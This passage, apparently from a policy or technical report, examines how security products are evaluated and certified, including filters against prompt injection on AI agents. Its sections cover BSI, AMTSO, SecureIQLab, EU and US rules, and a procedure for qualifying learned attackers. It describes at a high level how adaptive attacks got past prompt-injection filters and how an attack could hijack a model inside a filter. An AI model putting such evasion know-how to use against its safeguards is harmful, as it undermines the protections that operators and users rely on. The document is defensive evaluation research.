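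### The German guideline

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has made machine learning part of its written evaluation guidance. BSI's *Side-Channel Resistance* lists a guide to evaluating resistance against machine-learning attacks, alongside guides for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. All three belong to AIS 46, part of BSI's application notes for Common Criteria evaluations. The guides are based on the principle that evaluators must know the strongest attack methods before they can judge a chip's protections. An evaluator who tried only classical statistics would now struggle to meet that standard for many chips.

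BSI's *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cryptography* says that the best results come from combining machine learning with expert knowledge of where a system is likely to leak, and BSI does not treat a neural network as sufficient by itself. In 2018 its team won two categories of an international key-recovery contest by pairing a neural network with a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions to logical constraints. In 2020 an adapted version of the network won every prize awarded in the next contest, against a cipher with special side-channel protection. Because BSI builds strong attackers itself, it is better placed to question a laboratory's weak ones.

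### What carries over to security software

Worst-case access is the easiest part to adopt. A vendor can give the laboratory a filter's parameters, its numerical scores and a version with the surrounding protections switched off. The laboratory can then attack each layer separately before attacking the whole product, as Bronchain and Standaert did with the masks and the shuffling. Next, the laboratory can hide the scores, limit the queries and report how much each restriction reduces the attacker's success. Nasr and colleagues did part of this when they attacked MELON with and without details of how it works. A vendor would have to disclose if its product relies mainly on hidden scores.

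But full access to a filter does not give a laboratory the strongest possible attack on it. For a chip, researchers have proved which attack is optimal once the true distribution of the measurements is known, so the laboratory only has to estimate that distribution. No such proof exists for deceptive emails, so even a laboratory with every parameter of a filter has to search for text that defeats it, and may miss the most effective text.

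A maintained attack list would also help certify AI-based tools, but it should describe methods and leave the attack texts to each laboratory. A chip maker who learns of a new technique usually has to design a protection against it, whereas the vendor of a filter can simply train on the listed attacks. The list would also need more frequent revision than a list of hardware attacks.

Scoring effort is a good idea, but the smart card point values do not suit attacks on software. Suppose an expert spends three weeks training an attacker that gets past a publicly available filter, and anyone can then run it from a home computer within an hour. On ENISA's scale, identification scores 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. Exploitation scores only 2, for equipment. The total of 11 is well below 16, where the lowest rating begins. Even half a year's work by experts in several fields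 would only raise it to 16. Most attacks on software would score near the bottom of the scale, so the score would hardly distinguish a weak filter from a good one.

GlobalPlatform, an industry association for secure chips and devices, is working on a version for software. O’Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, explains that laboratories have applied the smart card method to products it was never meant for because there are few accepted alternatives. Points for the number of samples mean little when the attack is remote. The method also does little to account for attacks that combine several flaws. His example is an attack on the protected area of a phone's processor that used four vulnerabilities. Each scored only 6 to 8 points for identification, but together they gave the attacker control of the protected system. An attack on an AI agent may well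 have the same structure, with one weakness in the filter, another in the agent's memory and a third in its permissions.

His slides list agentic AI as a new topic under the time an attack takes, but it could affect the expertise required just as much. If a model does in an hour what took an expert three weeks, and a layman can operate it, identification in the example above drops from 9 points to 1. The score would then depend on which model the attacker can rent that month. A laboratory could record the attacker model's name and computing cost with the points, so that others can recalculate the score when models or prices change.

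The information bounds transfer least well to filters, because they rely on a distribution of measurements that the chip produces and the evaluators can sample. A filter's attacker writes the inputs, so there is no fixed distribution of attacks to estimate. Choosing inputs in response to earlier results also matters far more for filters. Bronchain and colleagues note that it improves side-channel attacks only marginally, but Nasr and colleagues used it to defeat most of the defences they tested. A laboratory can still borrow the comparison between training and fresh data. If an attacker succeeds far more often on its training tasks than on new ones, more varied training will probably make it stronger. If the two rates agree, that attacker may be near its limit, though a different attacker might still do better.

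AI-based filters also change faster than smart cards. Smart cards are often difficult or impossible to update, and ENISA assumes that a generation of cards stays in use for about three to five years. A model trained to attack one copy of a chip therefore remains useful against other copies for a long time, as does the evidence from testing the chip. A vendor can replace a filter overnight without the customer noticing. The laboratory would then have to retrain its attacker to learn whether the new version is stronger, and until it does, its measurements apply only to a version no longer in use.

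## What test laboratories, standards and law require now

Security software has no counterpart to the smart card industry's shared list of attacks. Buyers rely mostly on public comparative tests. Many of the laboratories that run these tests belong to the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security vendors and testers founded in 2008. AMTSO issues guidance and checks whether tests follow its procedural standard, but its rules are voluntary. AMTSO members were arguing about attacks created specially for testing long before language models could write such attacks.

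### The dispute over created samples

AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), which the members adopted in October 2009, presents the arguments on whether a tester should ever create new malware to test a product, without taking a side.

The main argument for creating malware for tests was that it was guaranteed to be new. Antivirus products relied heavily on signatures, patterns that identify known malware, but vendors had begun to advertise protection against previously unseen threats. Testing that claim requires malware for which no signature exists. Creating samples also makes testers less dependent on vendors, who supplied many of the samples used to test their own products. And it allows a fair test of a sweeping claim, such as protection against all programs that record keystrokes, because the tester can try techniques that criminals have not yet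 adopted.

Opponents replied that created samples were unlikely to resemble the malware that customers encounter. They argued that a competent tester could easily collect fresh samples, since more than 45,000 new ones appeared every day in 2009. A tester could also freeze a product and try it on malware that appeared later. Supporters answered that this no longer worked for products that consult the vendor's servers, because a tester can't freeze the servers. Opponents also worried that vendors would fill their signature databases with entries for files no customer would ever see.

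A separate objection concerned duplicates. A packer is a program that compresses another program, changing its bytes but not what it does. With ten packers, a tester can turn 1,000 samples into 10,000, but testing a product on the copies shows at most which packers it can handle.

The two sides disagreed about what "creation" meant. Some counted any change to a file as a new variant, while others counted only new functions. Under the second definition, GAMMA and similar generators don't create malware, because they insert clean content into existing malware. Both sides agreed that a model creates malware when it writes a new malicious program.

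The objection to duplicates applies fully to AI-generated attacks, because a learned attacker produces variants by default. For the same reason, the earlier calculation reduced 10,000 failed attempts to as few as 50. The objection about realism is weaker, at least for prompt injection. Testers of prompt-injection filters do not seem to have a daily supply of new attacks comparable to the malware of 2009, so relying on samples from criminals would leave most possible attacks untested.

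The novelty argument has become less reliable. If a vendor trained its filter on thousands of emails from one model, a new hostile email from that model is new only in its wording. A laboratory has to show that the attack's method is new to the product, which is much harder than showing that no identical text exists.

Learned attackers also make it harder to compare products fairly, a problem that hardly arose in 2009. At that time, a tester who created a sample could use it on every product. A learned attacker writes different attacks for each product, so the products' scores come from different sets of attacks. The best available remedy is probably to test every product with the same attacker, in the same initial state and with the same budget. The procedure is then the same for every product, but an attacker built on a model closely related to one vendor's may still perform differently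 against that vendor's product.

Testers seem to be growing more comfortable with attacks created for testing. In March 2026, AMTSO (2026) reported that its group on sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running suspicious files, was considering building its own benchmark samples. In June, AMTSO (2026) announced the programme for its October conference, which included a talk on using AI-powered "digital twins" of attack groups to test defences.

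### AMTSO's rules for products that protect agents

AMTSO published its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) as a draft in June and adopted them on 2 September, according to AMTSO's *Documents*. The rules described here are from the June draft. They cover any product that claims to protect AI agents, wherever it is deployed. A product gets credit for stopping the harm at any point, so a filter that misses a hidden instruction but blocks the resulting email still counts as having prevented the attack. An alarm raised after the data has left counts only as detection.

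The most useful rule is that a test case is normally valid only if the harm can occur in the same environment with the product absent or switched off. Under this rule, a laboratory would have had to discard all the static attacks that Nasr and colleagues ran against GPT-5 Mini, because they failed even with no defence in place.

Under a second AMTSO rule, if the protected model refuses an attack and the product did nothing to cause the refusal, the laboratory reports the refusal separately and gives the product no credit. Suppose 100 attacks each work half of the time on an unprotected agent. A single run without the product confirms about 50 of them as valid. The laboratory then switches on a filter that does nothing, and about 25 of the 50 fail anyway. Without the rule, a careless laboratory could credit the filter with stopping half the attacks, although it stopped none.

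The validity rule has a gap. Some attacks may target the security product, for example by hijacking a language model inside the filter and using the filter's permissions. Such an attack can't work when the filter is switched off, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude a weakness that the product introduced. The word "normally" in the rule allows exceptions, and testers should make one for these attacks.

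Because agents behave partly at random, the draft calls for testers to repeat runs and report the full spread of outcomes wherever randomness affects the result. It lets testers choose the number of runs. An attack that works one time in five will fail in a single run 80 per cent of the time, but in ten runs it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated runs make the result for that attack more certain, but testers should not count them as extra attacks in the sample when calculating how often attacks succeed.

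Testers should also disclose whether their scenarios came from their own staff, public research or participating vendors, and should avoid giving one vendor's contributions too much weight. They should report false positives separately, preferably by type of work. The draft suggests testing with legitimate activity that looks risky, such as an authorised bulk export or a developer-requested search for leaked passwords. The breakdown is useful because a filter such as ProtectAI v2 can raise far more false alarms on one type of text than on another.

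The draft suggests treating tests of attacks on an agent's memory as supplementary until the working group agrees on a common baseline. It does describe how to run them, by confirming both that the hostile entry was written and that it later took effect. Tests of attacks that pass between agents should at first involve only two agents. This caution is understandable, because such tests are hard to repeat, but it lets a laboratory follow the guidelines and still skip the attacks that Chu found missing from every benchmark in the survey.

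The draft covers the attacker in much less detail than the agent. Testers should record the agent's model, settings, tools and permissions, but the list does not include the model or people that wrote the attacks, how many attempts they had, what they knew about the product, or whether they could revise an attack after it failed. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same rules and reach opposite results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, for example, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but the adaptive search got past it in most scenarios. Both tests contain valid attacks, but a laboratory that ran only the static ones would find no failures. The requirement to state what was not tested would help only if that laboratory listed adaptive attacks among its omissions.

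### A current test plan

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0*, dated 4 March 2026, is a plan for one of the first public comparisons of products that screen the inputs and outputs of AI systems. SecureIQLab, a commercial laboratory in Texas, considered 18 products, including Google's Model Armor, which Nasr and colleagues had already attacked. The laboratory paid for the test, but vendors can buy the right to use the results in their marketing.

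The plan has 32 scenarios. Eight concern what users send to the system, 13 concern what the model sends back, and three concern documents that the system retrieves. The remaining eight test for false positives, for example with a security training text that discusses prompt injection or an order number that resembles a credit card number. Not every scenario involves a clever adversary. One tests whether the product blocks oversized prompts, and another tests whether it detects invented academic references. Standalone firewalls for AI agents are out of scope.

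SecureIQLab tests products with the vendor's recommended default settings. It uses automated scripts for scale and consistency, and human testers for creativity and evasion. It runs each case several times, but the published plan does not give the number of repetitions, a budget for the human testers or a rule for when they should stop. The plan allows five weeks between the start of testing and the vendors' review. Even if the laboratory tests products in parallel, there are up to 18 of them, and each seems unlikely to get the three person-months of attack work that ENISA suggests for a new smart card chip.

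The score for each attack depends on whether the product blocks it and whether it leaves a useful record:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 100% |
| Blocked but not logged | 75% |
| Logged but not blocked | 25% |
| Neither blocked nor logged | 0% |

The combined score is a poor measure of protection, although rewarding a good log is reasonable because a security team needs one to investigate. With equal weights, a product that blocks 70 of 100 attacks and logs all 100 scores 77.5 per cent, while one that blocks 80 and logs none scores 60. A product that scores 90 per cent overall could block every attack or let through 13 per cent of them. The published scale also has no row for a legitimate request that the product wrongly blocks. A buyer would need the separate counts to calculate a miss rate or a false positive rate.

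SecureIQLab's descriptions of its attacker do not quite match. The plan mentions scripts and manual work, while a press release from 24 March (SecureIQLab, 2026) describes AI agents that generate and adapt attacks, choose their order, and score the results. If the agents work as described, this is a learned attacker in a public product comparison. The same platform would then supply both the attacker and at least part of the grading, so the two might share blind spots. The agents also "learn from each engagement", so a product tested late could face a stronger attacker than one tested early. SecureIQLab could avoid this by starting each test from the same saved version of the agents. The plan isolates the vendors' environments from one another to prevent "shared learning effects", but does not specify whether this applies to the attacker.

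SecureIQLab planned to publish the comparison on 20 July 2026. No comparative results seem to have been public by early December, so readers cannot yet check whether Model Armor did better against this attacker than against the adaptive search.

Results exist from a related test of products that protect websites and their programming interfaces. SecureIQLab (2026) announced in March that the test would include three kinds of AI-assisted bot, and its *WAAP CyberRisk Validation* describes bots that change their attacks during a session. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab Cloud Web Application and API Protection CyberRisk Methodology v5.0* (2026) records that the test was published on 3 August, covered 12 products and was confirmed to comply with AMTSO's testing standard. A public test with an adaptive attacker can therefore meet that standard.

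That check covers how the test is conducted. SecureIQLab signed commitments for its AI security plan under the same version of the standard, which include notifying vendors publicly, treating all products equally, and disclosing conflicts of interest and funding. None of the commitments concerns the strength of the attacks, so "compliant" does not mean that the attacker was good.

### Large numbers of test cases

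Vendors also pay for tests of single products. The security company F5 commissioned SecureIQLab to test its AI Guardrails with 19,679 attacks in ten categories. On its web page, F5 publishes results for five of the categories, from 95.7 per cent for unsafe outputs to 99.7 per cent for harmful content and bias, and in other marketing it quotes an overall security score of 98.36 per cent. F5 says it had no part in designing or running the test. The page has no information on how SecureIQLab produced the attacks, whether they adapted to the product or how many legitimate requests the product blocked.

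If the overall score is the share of attacks blocked, about 323 of the 19,679 attacks got through. If the attacks were independent, the score's margin of error would be roughly 0.2 percentage points either way. But if they were variants of 200 basic ideas, and all variants of an idea succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about ten times as wide. F5 presents the number of attacks as a source of statistical confidence, which is justified only if most of them really differ.

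NSS Labs, another commercial laboratory, has a larger programme for what it calls AI Protection Systems. Its *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* announces a test method that covers prompt injection, evasion, behaviour under stress, the use of tools by agents, and performance. NSS Labs says the programme uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations, with several attack samples and variations in each scenario, and that the test equipment company Keysight helps to develop and run it. These descriptions give the number of variations but not the number of distinct weaknesses they can expose, so the programme is open to the old objection about repacked samples.

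NSS Labs developed the method with "the major players" among the vendors. NSS Labs (2026) also names Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft as collaborators on its background papers. Chip makers sit on the committee that maintains the smart card attacks, so vendor involvement isn't necessarily a defect. But it makes it more important to withhold the final attacks, and preferably the final attacker, from the companies whose products are being tested. NSS Labs expected to publish reports before the end of 2026, but none appear to be public yet.

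### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Public comparisons are voluntary, but product law is not. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main product requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The Act places many security tools in special categories that need stricter assessment:

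| Product | Category | May the manufacturer assess it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that searches for, removes or quarantines malware | Important, class I | Only if it fully applies recognised standards or specifications, or a suitable certification scheme |
| Firewalls and systems that detect or prevent intrusions | Important, class II | No |
| Products outside the listed categories | Ordinary | Yes |

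A class I manufacturer that can't meet the condition must use an outside body, as must every class II manufacturer. The outside body either examines the product's design and leaves the manufacturer to keep production consistent with it, or approves and monitors the manufacturer's whole quality system. A European cybersecurity certificate at level "substantial" or higher can be used instead, where a suitable scheme is available. Free and open-source products in these categories have an easier route if their technical documentation is public.

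The product's core function decides its category, and an implementing regulation of November 2025 describes the categories in more detail. A malware classifier sold as antivirus software clearly belongs in class I, and a network intrusion detector in class II. Prompt-injection filters are harder to classify, because a hostile email is not malicious software in the usual sense, and a filter that reads text inside an application may not be an intrusion prevention system. If a filter fits neither description, its manufacturer can assess it without an outside body. A filter offered only as an online service may fall outside the Act, because the Act covers remote processing mainly where a product depends on it.

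The Act binds manufacturers, but its requirements focus on the product's own security. A product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, with a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access. The manufacturer must assess the risks, test the product regularly and keep test reports in the technical documentation. None of these requirements sets a minimum detection rate, so an antivirus program that resists tampering and updates itself safely but misses a third of new malware might well satisfy most of them.

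A reliable way of evading a detector could arguably count as an exploitable vulnerability, since the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. On that reading, a manufacturer would have to deal with any practical evasion it knew about before selling the product. The Act doesn't mention learned attackers, but this duty would cover the practical evasions they revealed to the manufacturer. Manufacturers would also have an incentive to test with weak attackers, because the duty concerns known vulnerabilities and weak attackers reveal fewer of them. The duty to test regularly limits that incentive somewhat, but the Act doesn't define how strong the tests must be.

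More specific requirements could come from harmonised standards, which manufacturers can use to show that they comply. ETSI has been drafting separate standards for antivirus software and for firewalls and intrusion detection. A standard has this legal effect only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers of class I products can then avoid outside assessment by following the standard in full. If the standard contained only a fixed list of tests, a learned malware classifier could enter the market without being tested against an adaptive attack.

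### The European Common Criteria scheme

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482 created EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Certification under EUCC began in February 2025, and the Commission has since amended the scheme. It is voluntary unless another law requires a certificate. Vendors can't issue EUCC certificates to themselves, so they must go through an accredited laboratory and a certification body.

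EUCC's two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", correspond to vulnerability analysis at AVA_VAN levels 1 to 2 and 3 to 5 respectively. The EU's Cybersecurity Act requires evaluation at the high level to include penetration testing that assesses the product's resistance to skilled attackers. The laboratory must attack the product and judge the result by attack potential, and a vendor's own test report is not enough. The Cyber Resilience Act has no equally clear requirement for attack evidence.

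The scheme does not require the attacker to be a trained model. A laboratory certifying a smart card may have to use one in practice, because the supporting documents for smart cards already cover machine-learning attacks. There is no equivalent for software filters. Levels 4 and 5 are generally open only to products that follow a listed protection profile (a reusable set of requirements for one type of product) or belong to one of the scheme's two recognised technical domains, which are smart cards with similar devices, and hardware with a secure enclosure. A malware classifier would therefore normally stop at level 3, where the laboratory assumes an attacker of only "enhanced-basic" potential.

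However, the scheme does not forbid a learned attacker. A group of vendors, laboratories and authorities could write a protection profile for prompt-injection filters that specifies the attacker's access, budget and type. The difficulty would be technical, because the attack potential scale hardly distinguishes one software attack from another.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The strictest product rules in the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water networks. Under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, so an intrusion detector for a power grid can stay outside the high-risk category even if the grid depends on it. A recital guides interpretation and is not itself binding, but courts and authorities will probably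 follow this one.

A product covered by the exception can still fall into another high-risk category. A tool that judges the behaviour of individual employees, for example to identify likely data thieves, might count as workplace monitoring. It would then have to meet Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The attacks to address under that article include, where appropriate, inputs designed to make a model err, but the article does not prescribe a test attacker or a success rate.

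Under the EU AI Act as adopted, providers of most of the high-risk systems on its list of sensitive uses assess conformity themselves. SecureIQLab's March press release, however, presents 2 August 2026 as the date by which organisations had to show that high-risk AI systems had been independently evaluated. That date has also become unreliable, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules. Global Policy Watch headed its 2026 update on the Act "Timeline Relief".

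Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, is the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring testing by an attacker. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. An accompanying voluntary code of practice also expects evaluators to be as skilled as realistic misusers at drawing out a model's abilities. Few rules in this field set a standard for the tester's skill. Both apply to the model, however, so a company that sells a filter to put in front of it has no such duty.

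### Technical standards for testing AI

European AI standards come mainly from a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and international ones from a subcommittee of ISO and IEC. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), follows the work of both committees. Standards are voluntary by default, but laws can give them legal effect, as the Cyber Resilience Act does.

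ETSI's report on security testing, which includes measures of activity inside a neural network, contains no binding requirements. ETSI's standard EN 304 223, on baseline security for AI models and systems, requires developers who follow it to test what they release as part of a security assessment. It also recommends independent testers with skills relevant to AI. Developers can choose the attacker, so a company could comply by hiring two good human testers for a week or by training an AI attacker for a month.

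ISO and IEC have published more on test methods than on attackers. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The newer 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems more broadly, and the AI subcommittee has been preparing a part on red teaming, meaning tests in which people or programs play the attacker. A red-teaming standard would be a good place to set common rules for recording the attacker's model, access and budget, though certifiers would still need a way to judge whether the attacker was good enough.

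### Guidance and purchasing rules in the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to the Cyber Resilience Act. SecureIQLab's March press release cites a White House policy framework, also from March, that favours "industry-led standards" over new federal regulation. Most relevant federal documents are therefore advisory, and NIST writes many of them.

NIST's main publication on attacks against machine learning (lead author Vassilev) classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Laboratories can use the classification to write a precise threat model. According to the January 2024 edition, as quoted by Willison (2024), there is "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" for protecting models against hostile prompts, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to certify complete protection. The document, which NIST revised in 2025, does not set a pass mark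 or test procedure for security products.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is also voluntary. Its July 2024 supplement on generative AI describes red teaming by AI and people together. It says this can cost less than human work alone and suggests that people and machines may be better at finding different kinds of harm. This advice is sensible and agrees with the limited evidence on blind spots, but it only suggests that organisations consider using an AI attacker and sets no minimum level of skill for it.

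The most concrete federal evidence comes from a January 2025 test by the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, of an AgentDojo agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases, while the strongest new attack, which a red team developed for this agent, succeeded in 81 per cent. In a separate measurement, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt to 80 per cent with 25. The institute concluded that evaluations need to adapt to the system under test and should consider repeated attempts. Federal guidance does not yet require either, although they are two of the most important things to specify about a test attacker.

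Other agencies give similar but broader advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Six international cybersecurity agencies published guidance on careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) summarises joint guidance from 1 May 2026 that recommends adversarial testing, red teaming and continuous monitoring. The agencies also advise using agents only for defined, low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which reduces the damage from any attack that testing misses.

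The firmest US rules apply to government purchases. Agencies that run national security systems must generally buy commercial security products that have passed evaluation under the US Common Criteria scheme. NIAP, which runs the scheme, uses protection profiles that set out the required tests in advance for products such as firewalls and intrusion prevention systems. This makes results comparable across products but leaves little room for an attacker that adapts to the product being tested. Until a profile includes a learned attacker, an agency or company that wants to test with one will have to specify it in the purchase contract, including the access and number of attempts it gets.

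## Qualifying the attacker as a test instrument

A purchase contract can specify a learned attacker's access and number of attempts, but the buyer still needs evidence that the attacker is good at finding weaknesses. Suppose a buyer considers it equally likely that a filter has a serious weakness of some kind or that it has none. If there is one, the attacker finds it with probability *d*. When the attacker finds nothing, the probability that the filter has the weakness falls from 50 per cent to

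(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

The result is 9 per cent if the attacker finds 90 per cent of such weaknesses, but 44 per cent if it finds only 20 per cent, in which case the buyer has learned almost nothing from the test. Qualifying an attacker means estimating *d* for a stated class of tool, kind of weakness and budget. Other industries have had to qualify their test software and methods in a similar way.

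### Tool qualification in aviation and cars

Engineers use software tools to write and check the programs that fly an aircraft, and an error that a checking tool misses can still be in those programs during flight. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains DO-330, the aviation standard for these tools. The US regulator, the FAA, expects developers to meet the standard's objectives where they apply (*AC 20-115D*, 2017).

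DO-330 treats tools that can put an error into the software more strictly than tools that can only fail to detect one. A learned attacker does not normally change the product it tests, so the danger is that it misses something. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) explains that most tools fall into the lowest of five qualification levels, which has 14 objectives compared with 76 at the highest. The lowest level treats the tool as a black box, so nobody has to document how it was developed. According to Pothon, a stricter level applies if developers of the most critical software also use the tool's results to justify dropping other checks. A laboratory would be using its attacker in this way if it cancelled a human penetration test because the attacker had found nothing.

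A tool needs no qualification if somebody independently verifies its output. When a learned attacker succeeds, the laboratory can replay the attack and observe the harm, so the success counts whatever the quality of the attacker. A failure leaves nothing to replay, and the laboratory can verify it only by searching again with a better attacker. The attacker therefore needs qualification only for its failures, which are the evidence a certificate relies on.

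Under DO-330, the user writes requirements for the tool and then tests the installed tool against them in the environment where it will work. This is fairly easy for a program that checks source code against 50 written rules, because the user can prepare a few violations of each rule. The user cannot test a requirement like "Find any text that gets past the filter" this way, and has to replace it with a statistical one, such as finding at least 80 per cent of the weaknesses of six named kinds within 10,000 attempts.

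DO-330 also assumes that a tool behaves the same way each time. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) lists "means to ensure the determinism of the tool" among the points a qualification plan should cover. A learned attacker writes different attacks on every run, and some of its discoveries depend on that variety. A laboratory could fix the random seed, the number that starts the attacker's sequence of random choices, but it would then be qualifying only one run.

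Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* describes how ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, assigns a tool one of three confidence levels. The level depends on whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and on how likely somebody is to notice the malfunction. Tools at the lowest level need no qualification. A learned attacker would probably be placed at the highest level, because an attack it fails to find leaves no trace.

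ISO 26262 accepts several kinds of evidence, including a record of successful earlier use, but such a record is useful only if the version and conditions are comparable. An attacker that trains from scratch against each product has no fixed version, and the version that tested an earlier product may no longer exist.

### How laboratories validate a method

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard used to accredit laboratories, requires laboratories to validate test methods they develop themselves. They can do this by measuring reference materials with known properties, deliberately varying the conditions, or comparing results with another method or laboratory. They must validate a method again if they change it in a way that affects the results.

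These techniques suit an attacker better than the tool standards do, because they allow for results that vary. But they assume that repeated results scatter around one value, as measurements of lead in a water sample usually do. Ten runs of a learned attacker may produce nine complete failures and one breakthrough, so an average success rate describes them badly. It is better to report the share of runs that found a weakness.

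Comparisons between laboratories also require that they all measure the same thing and that measuring does not change it. Ten laboratories can meet these conditions by attacking copies of one frozen filter, but if they attack, in turn, a live service that learns from its logs, the tenth will face a different product from the first.

Chemists report a method's limit of detection, the lowest concentration it reliably detects. The equivalent for an attacker could be the hardest known weakness it finds in, for example, 95 per cent of runs.

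Some laboratories have relied on human responsibility instead. atsec's *Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation, Validation, Testing and Certification*, an undated policy apparently from 2023, treats AI as a supporting tool whose output people check, with evaluators responsible for the result. This works well for reports and successful attacks, but less well when the attacker fails, because its log shows only the attacks it tried. The policy also keeps customers' confidential information out of public AI tools, which would probably rule out running the attacker on a public service if the vendor had provided inside access.

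### A procedure for learned attackers

The steps below adapt these practices. Most have a precedent, but no certification scheme seems to require all the steps for a learned attacker.

The laboratory first declares the class of tool the attacker will test, the actions it may take, and its access, budget and starting material. The declaration should also list attacks that the attacker cannot produce, such as text hidden in images, because testing it on other weaknesses cannot qualify it for those.

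Next, the laboratory needs reference defences, which are security tools whose weaknesses it already knows. The closest precedent is the attack unit test of Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They modified image classifiers slightly so that every test image had an altered version that would fool the classifier, which meant that any correct attack had to succeed. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke the defences passed it. The test is much better at exposing weak attackers than at identifying strong ones, because an attacker can pass by finding only the kind of weakness that somebody thought to plant.

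The laboratory could plant a weakness in a prompt-injection filter by retraining the filter with one kind of hostile message labelled as harmless, such as false announcements of company policy. Narrowing the exception to policies about calendars, or to calendar policies in one language, makes the weakness harder to find. The laboratory knows which texts the weakness lets through, so it can grade the difficulty by counting how often a simple attacker writes one. A weakness might be easy if 1 in 100 of the attacker's texts gets through, moderate at 1 in 10,000 and hard at 1 in a million.

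The people who plant the weaknesses should not be the people who built the attacker. DO-330 has a similar rule at its two highest levels. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, the tool's developers should not write the user's test cases at those levels. The laboratory should keep a working attack for every planted weakness, to prove there is something to find. It should also check that each attack causes harm with the filter switched off.

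The number of separate weaknesses in the test limits the detection rate that the laboratory can claim for the attacker. If the attacker finds all *n* of them, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/*n*). Finding 29 out of 29 supports a rate of at least 90 per cent, and finding 59 out of 59 supports a rate of at least 95 per cent. This assumes that the weaknesses are independent examples of the declared kind, so 59 versions of one mistake would not support the 95 per cent rate.

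The laboratory then plots detection against budget. For each grade *g* and budget *b*,

*D*_g(*b*) = runs in grade *g* that found the weakness within *b* attempts / all runs in grade *g*.

With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Attempts allowed | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 6% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 58% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 84% | 12% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 85% | 31% |

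If the security claim allows an outsider 10,000 attempts, this attacker provides good evidence about easy weaknesses and very little about hard ones. The figures in the hard column are still rising, so more attempts would help. The figures in the moderate column have stopped at 85 per cent, which is suspicious because the simple attacker, with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, would find practically all the moderate weaknesses within 100,000 attempts. The learned attacker has probably narrowed to a few kinds of attack, and the laboratory should retrain it or run the simple attacker alongside it.

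Repeating each search with new random seeds shows whether the attacker missed weaknesses by chance. An average detection rate of 50 per cent can mean that each run has an even chance of finding any given weakness, or that every run finds the same half. Four runs would find about 94 per cent of the weaknesses in the first case but still only 50 per cent in the second, so the laboratory would need a different attacker to find the rest.

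Other attackers and skilled human testers should then work on the same set. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the purpose of qualification in aviation as providing confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the process the tool replaces. By this standard, an attacker that replaces a week of human testing should find at least as much as good testers would in that time. The comparison also exposes faults in the set, because a weakness that nobody finds may be impossible to exploit within the stated budget.

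A laboratory might prefer to run two unqualified attackers and trust their results if they agree. Pothon notes in *Dissimilar tools* that aviation's DO-330 mentions two separately developed tools as a possible alternative to qualifying one, but that the standards give no guidance and authorities may differ on whether to accept it. The idea looks weak for learned attackers, because two that share a blind spot will miss the same flaws and their results will still agree.

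The grader also needs to be tested on recorded attacks with known outcomes. Similarly, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a tool used to verify another tool may itself need qualification at DO-330's four higher levels if nobody checks its output.

Finally, the laboratory freezes the attacker and records everything that affects its behaviour, including the model's parameters, prompts, example attacks, software and grader. If the attacker trains against each product, the laboratory should freeze its starting state and training procedure, and count one complete training run as one trial. Models hosted by another company are harder to freeze because the company can change them. Team Atlanta, which won a 2025 contest between automated systems that find software flaws, ran an internal benchmark every day to watch for sudden changes. A laboratory could do the same with a small set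 of planted weaknesses, but a stable score would not prove that the model was unchanged.

| Step | Existing practice | Proposal for learned attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Declare use, actions and budget | Tool standards require a stated use | Also list attacks that the attacker cannot produce |
| Test on planted weaknesses | Attack unit tests and software competitions | Graded reference sets for each class of security tool |
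| Plot detection against budget | Some research papers report success by number of queries | Make the curve a condition of qualification |
| Repeat with new seeds | Common in research | Set a minimum and report misses for each weakness |
| Compare with other attackers and people | Laboratories compare methods under ISO/IEC 17025 | Use the same secret set and comparable budgets |
| Freeze and record the version | Tool standards require a recorded version | Include learned parameters, prompts, examples and hosted models |

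### The AI Cyber Challenge

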